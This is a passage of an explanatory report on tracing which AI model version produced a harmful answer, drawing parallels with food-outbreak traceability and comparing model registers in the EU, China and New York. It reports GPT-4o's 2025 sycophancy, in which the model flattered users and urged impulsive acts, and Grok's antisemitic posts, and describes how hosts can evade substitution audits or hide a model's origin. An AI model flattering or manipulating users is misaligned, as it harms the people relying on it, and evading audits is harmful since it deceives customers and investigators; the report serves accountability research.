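Supply records are useful only once investigators know which food to trace. In 2008 an outbreak of *Salmonella* Saintpaul, an uncommon type of the bacterium, caused about 1,500 confirmed illnesses. Many of the early patients remembered eating raw tomatoes, and in June the FDA warned consumers to avoid several kinds. Investigators traced the tomatoes back but found no common source. Illnesses among groups of people who had eaten at the same restaurants then led them to suspect hot peppers, which people often eat with tomatoes in salsa. Laboratories found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño pepper at a distributor in Texas, and later on a serrano pepper and in irrigation water at a farm in Mexico.

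The FDA lifted its tomato warning in July. By then tomato growers had lost sales commonly estimated at more than $100 million, although no laboratory had found the strain on a tomato. Investigators never entirely ruled out that tomatoes had played some part early on, but most of the growers who lost money had nothing to do with the outbreak. The failure to find a common tomato supplier was a clue that the suspicion was wrong, but slow and incomplete records made that clue hard to interpret. When investigators find no common source, they can't easily tell whether it's because the product didn't cause the outbreak or because the records are bad.

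In the spring of 2018, romaine lettuce from around Yuma, Arizona, infected 210 people with *E. coli*, and five died. Investigators identified the food, but the records led to dozens of fields, and no single farm, packer or distributor could explain all the cases. The strain turned up in water from an irrigation canal in the area. During another outbreak that autumn, the authorities told Americans two days before Thanksgiving not to eat any romaine. Packages generally didn't show where the lettuce had been grown, so shoppers could not have followed a narrower warning. Six days later the authorities limited the warning to romaine from parts of California. Academic researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that the second outbreak cost $276 million to $343 million.

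The FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024, and in at least ten of them it has not identified the food that made people ill.

### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a large outbreak of *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes prolonged diarrhoea, showed how much time can be lost when records are missing. The Outbreak Database's *2026 Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Infections Associated with Lettuce* lists 12,883 illnesses reported from 21 states.

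Many of the patients had eaten at the restaurant chain Taco Bell. Michigan officials examined what 190 of them had ordered there and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce, according to *Iceberg lettuce served at Taco Bell in 5 states linked to Cyclospora* (2026) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because lettuce goes into much of what Taco Bell sells and healthy customers may have eaten it almost as often. It resembles the early evidence against tomatoes. Investigators needed supply records to test whether the lettuce was the source.

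The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group that wants the traceability rule in force, says that Taco Bell took nearly two weeks to hand over its records. The supplier, Taylor Farms, then took nearly a week to locate the Mexican farms that had grown the lettuce. An investigation has to wait for the slowest firm to reply. These two steps alone took nearly three weeks, and bagged lettuce seldom keeps much longer than that.

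The group argues that the suspended rule would have required Taco Bell to provide its records within 24 hours. It is probably right about this requirement, since the older rule exempts restaurants and the new one covers large chains. But the 24 hours start when the FDA requests the records, and the group describes a delay that held up state epidemiologists. A legal deadline also would not have guaranteed complete records, as the spring exercises showed. Food Safety Magazine's *Congress Urged to Prevent FDA Traceability Rule Delay* (2026) reports that a coalition of consumer and food-safety groups cited the outbreak in August when it asked Congress to lift the bar on enforcement.

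Taylor Farms de Mexico, the company's Mexican processor, announced its recall on 17 July. It said the FDA's tracing pointed to one possible source, an independent farm that accounts for less than 1% of the US iceberg supply. But the company removed all its iceberg lettuce from the region, according to CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus*. When the evidence against a single farm is still provisional, a company has good reason to recall more than that farm's produce, even though other growers lose sales.

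The FDA also had to withdraw a positive laboratory result that turned out to be false, but the case against the lettuce didn't depend on that test. In late August the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, concluded from patient interviews and supply records that the lettuce had made people sick (CDC, *Cyclospora Outbreak, July 2026*, 2026). *FDA found Cyclospora at Taylor Farms lettuce operation* (Beach, 2026) reports that the FDA later found the parasite where the lettuce was grown and processed. In 2008 the interviews had pointed to tomatoes, but neither supply records nor laboratory tests ever confirmed that tomatoes were the source.

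### Finding the source and removing the product

Identifying the lettuce supplier did not by itself take its lettuce off the market. Fortune (2026) reported on 17 July that the FDA had identified a single supplier but was still working with it to find out whether contaminated lettuce remained on sale. Taco Bell had agreed to stop using the supplier's lettuce, but other businesses sold it too. The federal warnings didn't name the company, so shoppers and small restaurants couldn't act on them. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the supplier was Taylor Farms.

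Much of the harm happened before the recall. Most of the illnesses began before 17 July, according to the FDA (2026). According to a later update, the firm's customer information showed that the recalled lettuce had been sold to consumers in Mexico. Identifying those sales required tracking the lettuce forward, which depended on the supplier's knowledge of its customers, the weakest part of the records in the 2009 test.

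In the ByHeart recall, tracing was hardly a problem, but removal failed. ByHeart, an American maker of infant formula, recalled two lots in early November 2025 after investigators linked its formula to cases of infant botulism, a rare illness that can cause paralysis. Within days it extended the recall to everything it sold, so shop workers no longer needed to check lot codes. Even so, inspectors kept finding the formula in shops for weeks, and in December the FDA sent warning letters to Walmart, Target, Kroger and Albertsons.

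The retailers knew the brand and had it in their own stock systems, so better lot records would not have fixed this. Somebody in each shop still had to receive the notice, clear the shelf and block the product's sale at the till. A recall can fail at any of those steps, and the firm that announced it may not find out unless someone visits the shops.

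## What counts as a version, and how an outsider can test which model is running

A version is one fixed state of an AI system's weights and every other component that can change its outputs. It is the nearest equivalent of a lot in the food industry, where a firm can recall a single lot of lettuce only if it has divided its lettuce into lots. Most customers see only a product or model name, which can stay the same for months while engineers change the model's weights, its instructions or the machines that run it.

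### The fields of a version

An investigator needs more than the weights and the standing instructions to rebuild the state that produced the harmful answer. Hosts often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time, a practice called quantisation, which slightly changes the answers. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it then draws one using settings such as "temperature", which controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Many models also have an adjustable reasoning effort, meaning how long they work on a problem before answering. Customers pay for this effort but often can't see it, so *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit it from outside.

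The table shows the fields for the pharmacy chatbot's answer of 25 millilitres. The values are invented and are based on the assumption that the overflow model wrote the answer.

| Field | Value for Saturday's answer | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Overflow, because the main servers were full | Software firm |
| Weights | Overflow company's model, identified by a hash of the file | Overflow company |
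| Numerical precision | 8 bits per weight | Overflow company |
| Serving software and hardware | Release 5.2, on one type of chip | Overflow company |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 | Overflow company |
| Reasoning effort | Low | Software firm |
| Standing instructions | Twelfth edition, which asks for short answers | Software firm |
| Text passed to the model | The customer's question, without the leaflet | Software firm |
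| Reference documents | March edition of the leaflet | Pharmacy |
| Tools | Dose calculator, unavailable on this route | Software firm |
| Filters | Fourth edition | Software firm |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it is practically certain to change if anyone alters the file. A software firm that regards its instructions as a trade secret can therefore hand over only the hash at first and show the text later to an investigator, who can check that the text matches the hash.

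No firm in the table knows every part of the version. The overflow company, for example, could keep perfect records of its model and still not know that the leaflet was missing.

Very fine distinctions also cause problems. If every combination of values counted as a separate version, a busy service might go through thousands in a week, and most would cover too few answers for anyone to notice a pattern. Food firms face the same choice when they set the size of a lot. One workable compromise is to give a release number to whatever engineers change deliberately, such as weights, instructions, tools and filters, and to record the route and server for each answer in a deployment log. An official register, if there were one, could then list releases without tracking every request.

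Even a complete version determines only the probability of each answer. Suppose the overflow model gives the wrong dose once in a thousand times. An investigator who rebuilds the exact version and asks the question a thousand times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). She would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%.

### Faults that the model's name did not reveal

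On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new model was sycophantic, and it not only flattered people but also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's early diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several training changes had each looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

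Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, people using "GPT-4o" could have used at least three versions: the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with the revised instructions. During the rollout and the rollback, two people using it at the same time could have got different versions.

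The name "GPT-4o" could not have shown which version had this fault, because it never changed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it didn't announce this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Someone who complained on Wednesday and tried to reproduce the problem in a new conversation would have been talking to the earlier model. A dated release number would have been enough to tell the versions apart, except during the hours when both were running.

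In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, published antisemitic posts that praised Hitler, apparently without any change to its weights. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes Grok's developer, xAI, as blaming an update to code upstream of the chatbot. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update introduced outdated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. It was live for 16 hours. Wccftech reproduces a passage in which xAI says the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

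Elon Musk, xAI's founder, gave a different impression in a 12 July post quoted by Maginative. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through its standing instructions, but that too much garbage was "coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts could be true, if the old instructions brought out a tendency that the weights already had. To find out, an investigator would have to run the same weights with and without those instructions. The investigator could not tell from the model's name what the instructions were or during which 16 hours they applied. xAI has since removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new standing instructions. Publishing them helps with later incidents, but this fault came from code upstream of the chatbot, so someone reading the official instructions might not have seen it.

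Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults in how the company ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, its routing system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic increased the share sharply, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports the 16% figure.

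About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. If a person's first message went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably went to the same one. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The other two faults began in late August. On misconfigured servers, the software sometimes gave a high probability to characters that rarely belong in an answer, so an English reply might contain Thai or Chinese. Elsewhere, parts of the software worked at 16-bit precision and other parts at 32-bit, and their results differed on which token was most probable. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens then sometimes dropped the top one. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations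 ran before it and whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the fault there.

Neither the name "Claude Sonnet 4" nor a dated release number could have distinguished these faults. Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers. To explain one bad answer, an investigator would need to know which server handled that request. Anthropic's own engineers struggled with this, partly because the company's privacy controls limit their access to users' conversations. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), posted on 9 September, reported two faults, and the full report eight days later reported three.

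In April 2026 Anthropic traced another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March it had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, so Claude continued working but lost track of why it had made its choices. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and one test later showed a 3% drop in performance.

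None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the same models. An outsider who suspected a problem with the weights and tested them through the API would have found nothing wrong. An answer can also involve more than one model. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, and that users could see this only in detailed logs.

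### Comparing samples from a hosted model

All of those accounts came from the companies. An outsider who doesn't trust the company, or gets no answer from it, has to work from the model's outputs.

Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three non-Llama models a standing instruction that they were Llama, made by Meta, and most of the answers followed it. Without that instruction, the models usually gave their family name correctly, but almost never their size or numerical precision. Comparing answers word for word fails too. Even with randomness switched off, the same model on different companies' servers never produced exactly the same text as the researchers' own copy over 100 questions.

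Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole samples of answers. Their test needs a trusted source, such as a copy of the published weights that the tester runs herself. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from the trusted copy and ten from the service.
2. She takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. She does this for pairs within each set and for pairs across the two sets.
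3. She adds the average agreement within the trusted set to the average agreement within the service's set, and subtracts twice the average agreement between the sets.
4. She shuffles all the answers together, deals them into two random sets and repeats the calculation many times, to see how large the result gets by chance.

If both sources have the same probabilities, the expected result of step 3 is zero. For example, a trusted copy might answer a single prompt with the one-token answer "2.5" 90% of the time and "25" the rest, while the service gives each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the service agree with probability 0.5, and one from each source also agree with probability 0.5. The expected result is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32, so the sources differ. This calculation is a form of maximum mean discrepancy.

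With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration, such as lower precision or a hidden watermark, about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would.

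Lower precision, a watermark or a badly implemented setting can each produce a difference, and the test doesn't identify the cause, so a difference doesn't show that the companies behind those eleven services were dishonest. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no audited company saw the results before publication.

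A host can avoid detection fairly easily. Cai and colleagues simulated one that answered only some requests with a lower-precision copy of the advertised model. When the copy's share of requests fell to 20%, the test did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the advertised model.

Anthropic's routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst and 0.8% for most of August. At the lower rate, a sample of 250 answers would include about two affected ones, so an outside test of this kind would probably have missed the fault, even though it reached nearly a third of Claude Code's users. The tester would also have had no trusted copy of the model to compare against, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, though she could have compared the service's answers with earlier ones if she had saved some.

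Cai and colleagues found two stronger kinds of evidence, but both need the host's cooperation. Some services return the probabilities of tokens along with the text, and these can reveal even a change in numerical precision. In March 2025 Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and several others didn't provide them. A host can also run the model in a sealed area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, which can issue evidence of the software and weights it is running. This slowed a small model by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

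### Substitution in practice

Some sellers have more reason to deceive than a large cloud company does. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the access comes from. The researchers found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. They audited three in depth, testing eight models on each.

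Their main tool was a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a controlled test where the researchers knew which model was running, the program wrongly flagged 3% of the services that ran the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. False positives at that rate would explain perhaps one of the 11 mismatches. Gao and colleagues' sample comparison missed almost 19% of substitutions in the same test.

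In some mismatches, the model appeared to be more expensive than the one the customer paid for. GPT-4o-mini on one service looked more like the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-5-mini on another looked like GPT-5. A seller gains little from such a substitution, so the cause may be careless routing or an error in the fingerprinting.

Some services that passed the identity check still performed badly. Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on questions from a medical licensing exam, while the three resold versions averaged about 37%. The program still matched all three to Gemini-2.5-flash, two of them closely. Zhang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have accepted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong. This is the strongest evidence here for defining a version by more than its weights.

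Newer tests are designed to distinguish dishonest substitution from ordinary differences in how honest companies run a model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This improves on the 2024 test, which lost its power when 20% of the answers were substituted, though the two experiments used different models and kinds of substitution.

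Even with those error rates, the test can produce many false accusations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 services substitute models. With a detection rate of 69% and the worst false-alarm rate, the test would catch about 35 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 66 of the 950 honest services, so roughly two in three flagged services would be honest. Somebody has to investigate each case, as with alerts on medicine packs. Repeating the test may not help, because an honest service with unusual settings may fail every time.

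Other researchers look for signals that persist when the standing instructions change. *KBF* (2026) tests where a model's factual knowledge ends, since two models rarely reproduce exactly the same facts. *AgentProv* (2026) gives the model a situation and a set of tools, then records which tool it calls. Small changes to the instructions affect a model's wording much more than they affect this choice. In 630 comparisons between different models or training stages, *AgentProv* distinguished the two every time. It suits AI agents, but it needs a trusted reference for the advertised model, and it might have nothing to measure in a pharmacy chatbot that only writes text.

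All these methods test a service using many answers, but the customer in the pharmacy case has only one. A tester could at most calculate which model was more likely to have written it. Suppose the main model handles 95% of dose questions and answers 25 millilitres once in 10,000 times, while the overflow model handles 5% and gives that answer once in 100. Out of a million questions, the main model would produce 95 such answers and the overflow model 500, so the probability that the overflow model wrote the customer's answer is about 84%. That is a good reason to examine it first, but a court might want stronger evidence. The tester would also need both models exactly as they were on Saturday and tens of thousands of test questions, and would have to trust the software firm's account of how it split the traffic.

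*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders often have to check a service after the event, without having chosen the questions or seen any internal logs. Its method relies on the reasoning summaries that some services show to users, so it can help only where somebody kept the summary.

### Where a modified model came from

The firm running a model may have built it from someone else's open-weight model. In the pharmacy case, the software firm openly modified a laboratory's model, but another firm might do the same and claim to have trained its own. If the laboratory's model turns out to have a dangerous fault, investigators will want to find the models built from it.

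Testing whether one model was derived from another is close to a solved problem when the tester has both sets of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the order of a model's hidden units (its internal processing elements). That order is arbitrary because training starts from random weights, so unit 500 of one model bears no special resemblance to unit 500 of another trained separately. Further training of a finished model changes the units but mostly leaves them in place. The test pairs the units of the two models by similarity and checks whether the pairs line up in the same order. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely, so the tester can calculate exactly how improbable the observed match would be.

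Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it correctly separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. The test still matched one model to its parent after further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the parent originally. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

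A firm that wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the hidden units without changing any of its answers, and the simple test then fails. But each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together to keep the outputs the same. Zhu and colleagues' second test therefore matches the two models' units once by each set and checks whether the matchings agree. Unlike the simple test, it doesn't give exact probabilities, but it worked on all the same pairs of models, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also show which layers of a larger model someone used to build a smaller one.

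Neither test detects distillation, in which a firm trains a new model, from a random start, on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a model as independent. A distilled model might well learn the original's mistake about doses, but these tests would find no relation between the two.

Testers usually can't obtain the weights of a suspected descendant, but the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) needs only its answers. The tester gives the suspect and its supposed parent the same random prompts and counts how often their next tokens match. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so a raw score of, say, 40% means little by itself. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with each of a group of unrelated control models, and concludes that it is a descendant only if it agrees with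 the supposed parent significantly more than with any control.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the parent-child pairs that the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real pairs. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than most commercial models, so the test may not be as accurate on those. Heavy retraining can erase the resemblance between parent and child, and poorly chosen controls can distort the baseline. They also don't claim that the test can identify a model that a firm has deliberately disguised.

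A model can also have several relatives, since developers sometimes merge models or modify one that someone else had already modified. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore presents a method that returns a set of candidates, meant to include every true relative with a chosen level of confidence. For a safety warning, a set is probably more useful than a single match, because missing a descendant may do more harm than contacting an unaffected firm. But a tester can examine only the models she knows about, so she won't find a copy that a company uses privately. A match alone also doesn't show which of two related models came first.

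### The same weights on many companies' servers

Even a perfect test of which model is running would not show who ran it. The nine companies that Gao and colleagues audited all sold the same few Llama models. If they all served the published weights faithfully, their answers would be statistically identical, and no analysis of the text could distinguish the companies. Unusual settings might identify a host, but the host can change them at any time, and anyone else can copy them. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model is also a possible source of its output.

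Identifying a closed model's weights at least points to the developer, who may be able to find the account. But that account may belong to a reseller. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow services. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper appeared. A customer of such a service could prove that she hadn't received the model she paid for and still have nobody to complain to.

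## Registers of models and the parties behind them

A model register is an official list of AI models or systems that names the party responsible for each. It is meant to give investigators someone to contact, whereas testing a chatbot's answers can only suggest which model wrote them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares such a register with company registration, which requires a company to name an agent who can accept legal papers for it. Lawsuits and enforcement actions start with the delivery of those papers, so a company without an agent is hard to bring before a court.

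Registers may list parties, models or deployed systems. In the pharmacy case, a register of parties might list the software firm and the overflow company. A register of models might list the models each of them runs, and a register of deployed systems might list the pharmacy's chatbot. The customer could look up only the chatbot, because she has never heard of the other firms. The chatbot's entry would help the investigator find those firms only if it also named the models behind the chatbot.

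### A proposal for frontier models

McKernon and colleagues propose national registers of frontier models (the most capable ones). Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. To keep thousands of low-risk models off the list, they suggest thresholds: at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, or 10¹² parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) active while the model runs. For models trained mainly on subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make such work easier, 10²³ operations would be enough to require registration.

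Each entry would list the developer's legal name, trade names, company or tax number, address and emergency contact. It would also give the model family's name, a unique name for each version, the date of deployment, and whether the version is on the market or recalled. Developers would describe the model's size, training, purpose, openness and security, and share the results of any evaluations they had run. If the model runs in a cloud, they would name the cloud company so that an investigator could identify the host.

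Developers could group similar models into a family and describe only the most capable ones in full. A new version would need a full description if it exceeded the rest of its family by, say, 20% in size, training computation or data, or in a dangerous ability. For other versions, the developer would report only the name. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues consider quarterly updates too burdensome, and think entries updated once a year or less often would go out of date.

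These rules suit a government that wants to know about powerful models early, but they are less useful for investigating an incident. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was probably not 20% larger than its predecessor, so the register would have listed only its name. Even a distinct name would have helped, because OpenAI used the same name for both versions, but only if OpenAI had to report the new version on release. A register that recorded which version was running on just two days a year would have had about a 2% chance of recording one that ran for four days (4 ÷ 182).

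Under the proposed register, developers would describe their own monitoring of deployed systems: which safety measures they track, what level triggers a response, and when they tell the authorities. The government would not monitor the systems itself, at least initially. McKernon and colleagues give two reasons for this, the burden on developers and the lack of robust national standards for such monitoring. They acknowledge that a government relying on companies' own monitoring sees less, and that companies could doctor or withhold information. Leaving out government monitoring makes the register cheaper to run, but an investigator would still have to find out what was running on the day of an incident.

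### Registers in the EU, China and the United States

The EU's AI Act creates a database of "high-risk" systems. Its main entries cover stand-alone systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must enter its name and contact details, along with the system's trade name, purpose, status and any other reference that helps to trace it. Public authorities that use a listed system must register themselves and link their use to the provider's entry, but private companies don't have to. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

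A provider that decides its system falls under a listed use but poses no significant risk must still register it. Otherwise, a company could keep a system out of the database by judging it harmless. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps the registration duty but reduces the information required. The provider must also document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and national authorities can ask to see it.

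The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), those for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems already on the market in December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in 2026 and never substantially changed may therefore never appear in the database. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably not appear either, because advice on doses isn't clearly among the listed uses.

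China's system is already in use and covers both models and the products built on them. Companies must file generative AI services that could influence or mobilise the public. If an app only calls a model that has already been filed, its provider registers the app with the local regulator instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办) counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October 2026 in its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

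The notice also requires apps to display the model's name and its filing or launch number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Of the rules compared here, this is the most useful to the public, because anyone can look up the number without knowing anything about the companies involved. But if the number is only on the details page, a screenshot of the conversation won't include it.

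China has a separate register of algorithms. It covers recommendation algorithms and tools for synthetic text, voices and images, again where the service could influence or mobilise the public, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). According to McKernon and colleagues, providers give their name, the field of application and a self-assessment. A single chatbot may therefore need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing.

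New York State will require large frontier developers to register from 1 January 2027. Under the state's RAISE Act, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must list every name the company does business under, its main address and New York offices, its significant owners, and three contacts who must answer government inquiries. A privately held developer must also name anyone who held 5% or more in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes.

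New York's statute requires a list of developers but not of their models. The state office in charge could change that, because the statement developers file must include any information the office requires. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, confirms that the office can make rules. California's frontier AI law has no equivalent registration, but it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York requires the same documents. The reports contain some of the information a model register would, but each company publishes its own. A 2023 federal executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January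 2025.

The table compares the proposal with the three main registers.

| Field | McKernon and colleagues' proposal | EU database | China's generative AI filings | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Frontier models | High-risk systems, and systems their providers judged exempt | Public-facing services and apps that call them | Large frontier developers |
| Responsible party | Developer | Provider | Company offering the service | Developer and its significant owners |
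| Contact details | Yes, including for emergencies | Yes | Not in the public list | Three contacts, not published |
| Name of model or system | Each version | Trade name and any tracing reference | Model name and number | None required by the statute |
| Deployer | No, but the cloud company if there is one | Public authorities only | Apps registered locally | No |
| Updates | Twice a year | Provider must keep the entry current | Notices every two months list changes | Every two years, or on a material change |

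The oldest register that McKernon and colleagues describe began in New York City in 2019 and lists algorithmic tools used by the city's agencies. Each entry gives the agency, the tool, its purpose and the date it came into use. A resident who wants to challenge an automated decision can start with the agency that made it. A city can set up such a register more easily than a state or country can, because it can simply instruct its own departments.

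### What an entry gives an investigator

An up-to-date contact saves time. Taco Bell took nearly two weeks to hand over its records in the lettuce outbreak, and an investigator who first has to work out which company to ask loses even more time. If one of New York's three contacts has left the company, investigators can try the other two. But the public list leaves out the contacts, so an injured person or her lawyer would have to go through the state office.

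The legal entity matters more when the company doesn't want to be found, because a lawsuit has to be brought against the company behind a trade name. New York's list of former owners could help if a privately held developer has changed hands since the incident. In the pharmacy case, the investigator could have learned from such an entry who owned the overflow company, if that company was large enough to need one. The entry would not have shown that the overflow company was working for this pharmacy.

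A register could also give the investigator a reference copy of the model, which outside testers of closed models usually lack. None of the registers in the table requires developers to deposit their weights, but a law could make developers keep every registered version for some years. Storage would not be a serious obstacle, since a model with 10¹² parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive.

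A better objection to a government archive of frontier weights is that it would be an obvious target for theft. McKernon and colleagues point to a 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management that affected 22.1 million records. It would be safer for developers to keep the copies themselves and give the register only a hash of each one, so that an investigator could check the copy she receives against the hash. The copy would still include only the weights, not the rest of the version.

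### Outdated and missing entries

A register entry can be accurate and still not match what is running. An entry for Claude Sonnet 4 would have been correct throughout August 2025, when Anthropic's routing system sent some requests for that model to the wrong servers. An entry for Grok would also have been correct in July 2025, when Grok was running on outdated instructions. A dishonest reseller could also display a registered model's genuine number while answering with a cheaper model, just as a genuine serial number can be copied onto a fake medicine pack.

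Entries also go out of date. In September and October 2026, the Chinese regulator recorded a change to just one filing, although 1,112 services were on file at the end of August. If each service had changed only once a year, there would have been about 185 changes in those two months. Some companies may have filed new models as separate services, which would count as additions. Even so, the filings evidently don't reflect every update to the weights or instructions, so they are more useful for identifying the company than the version.

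Most modified open-weight models are not in any official register. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. That is roughly 1,500 times the number of generative AI services on file in China. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of the models are experiments that never reach the public, but an investigator can't tell in advance which ones somebody has put into a product.

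One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Some were further trained, and others were copies with lower numerical precision. The software firm's model in the pharmacy case would be a further-trained descendant. Its extra training would fall far below the proposed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would probably not be on a frontier register even if the original model were.

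Hugging Face works as an informal register. Each model has a unique identifier containing the name of the account that uploaded it. Developers can also name the parent model and add a model card, which describes what the model is for and how it performs. But an account name doesn't have to belong to an identifiable person, and Laufer and colleagues found cards for only 67% of the models, leaving about 600,000 without one.

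Most of the models without cards had no recorded relatives, but they may still have been derived from other models. Developers usually name a model's parent in the card's header, so a model without a card often has no recorded parent. Descent tests might identify the parent, but only after someone has a reason to examine the model.

Documentation also gets shorter from one generation to the next. Where a parent model and its derivative both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average. Length is a rough measure of adequacy, since a short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's. But about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and a card filled in by software is unlikely to include details such as a misprinted dose table in the new training data.

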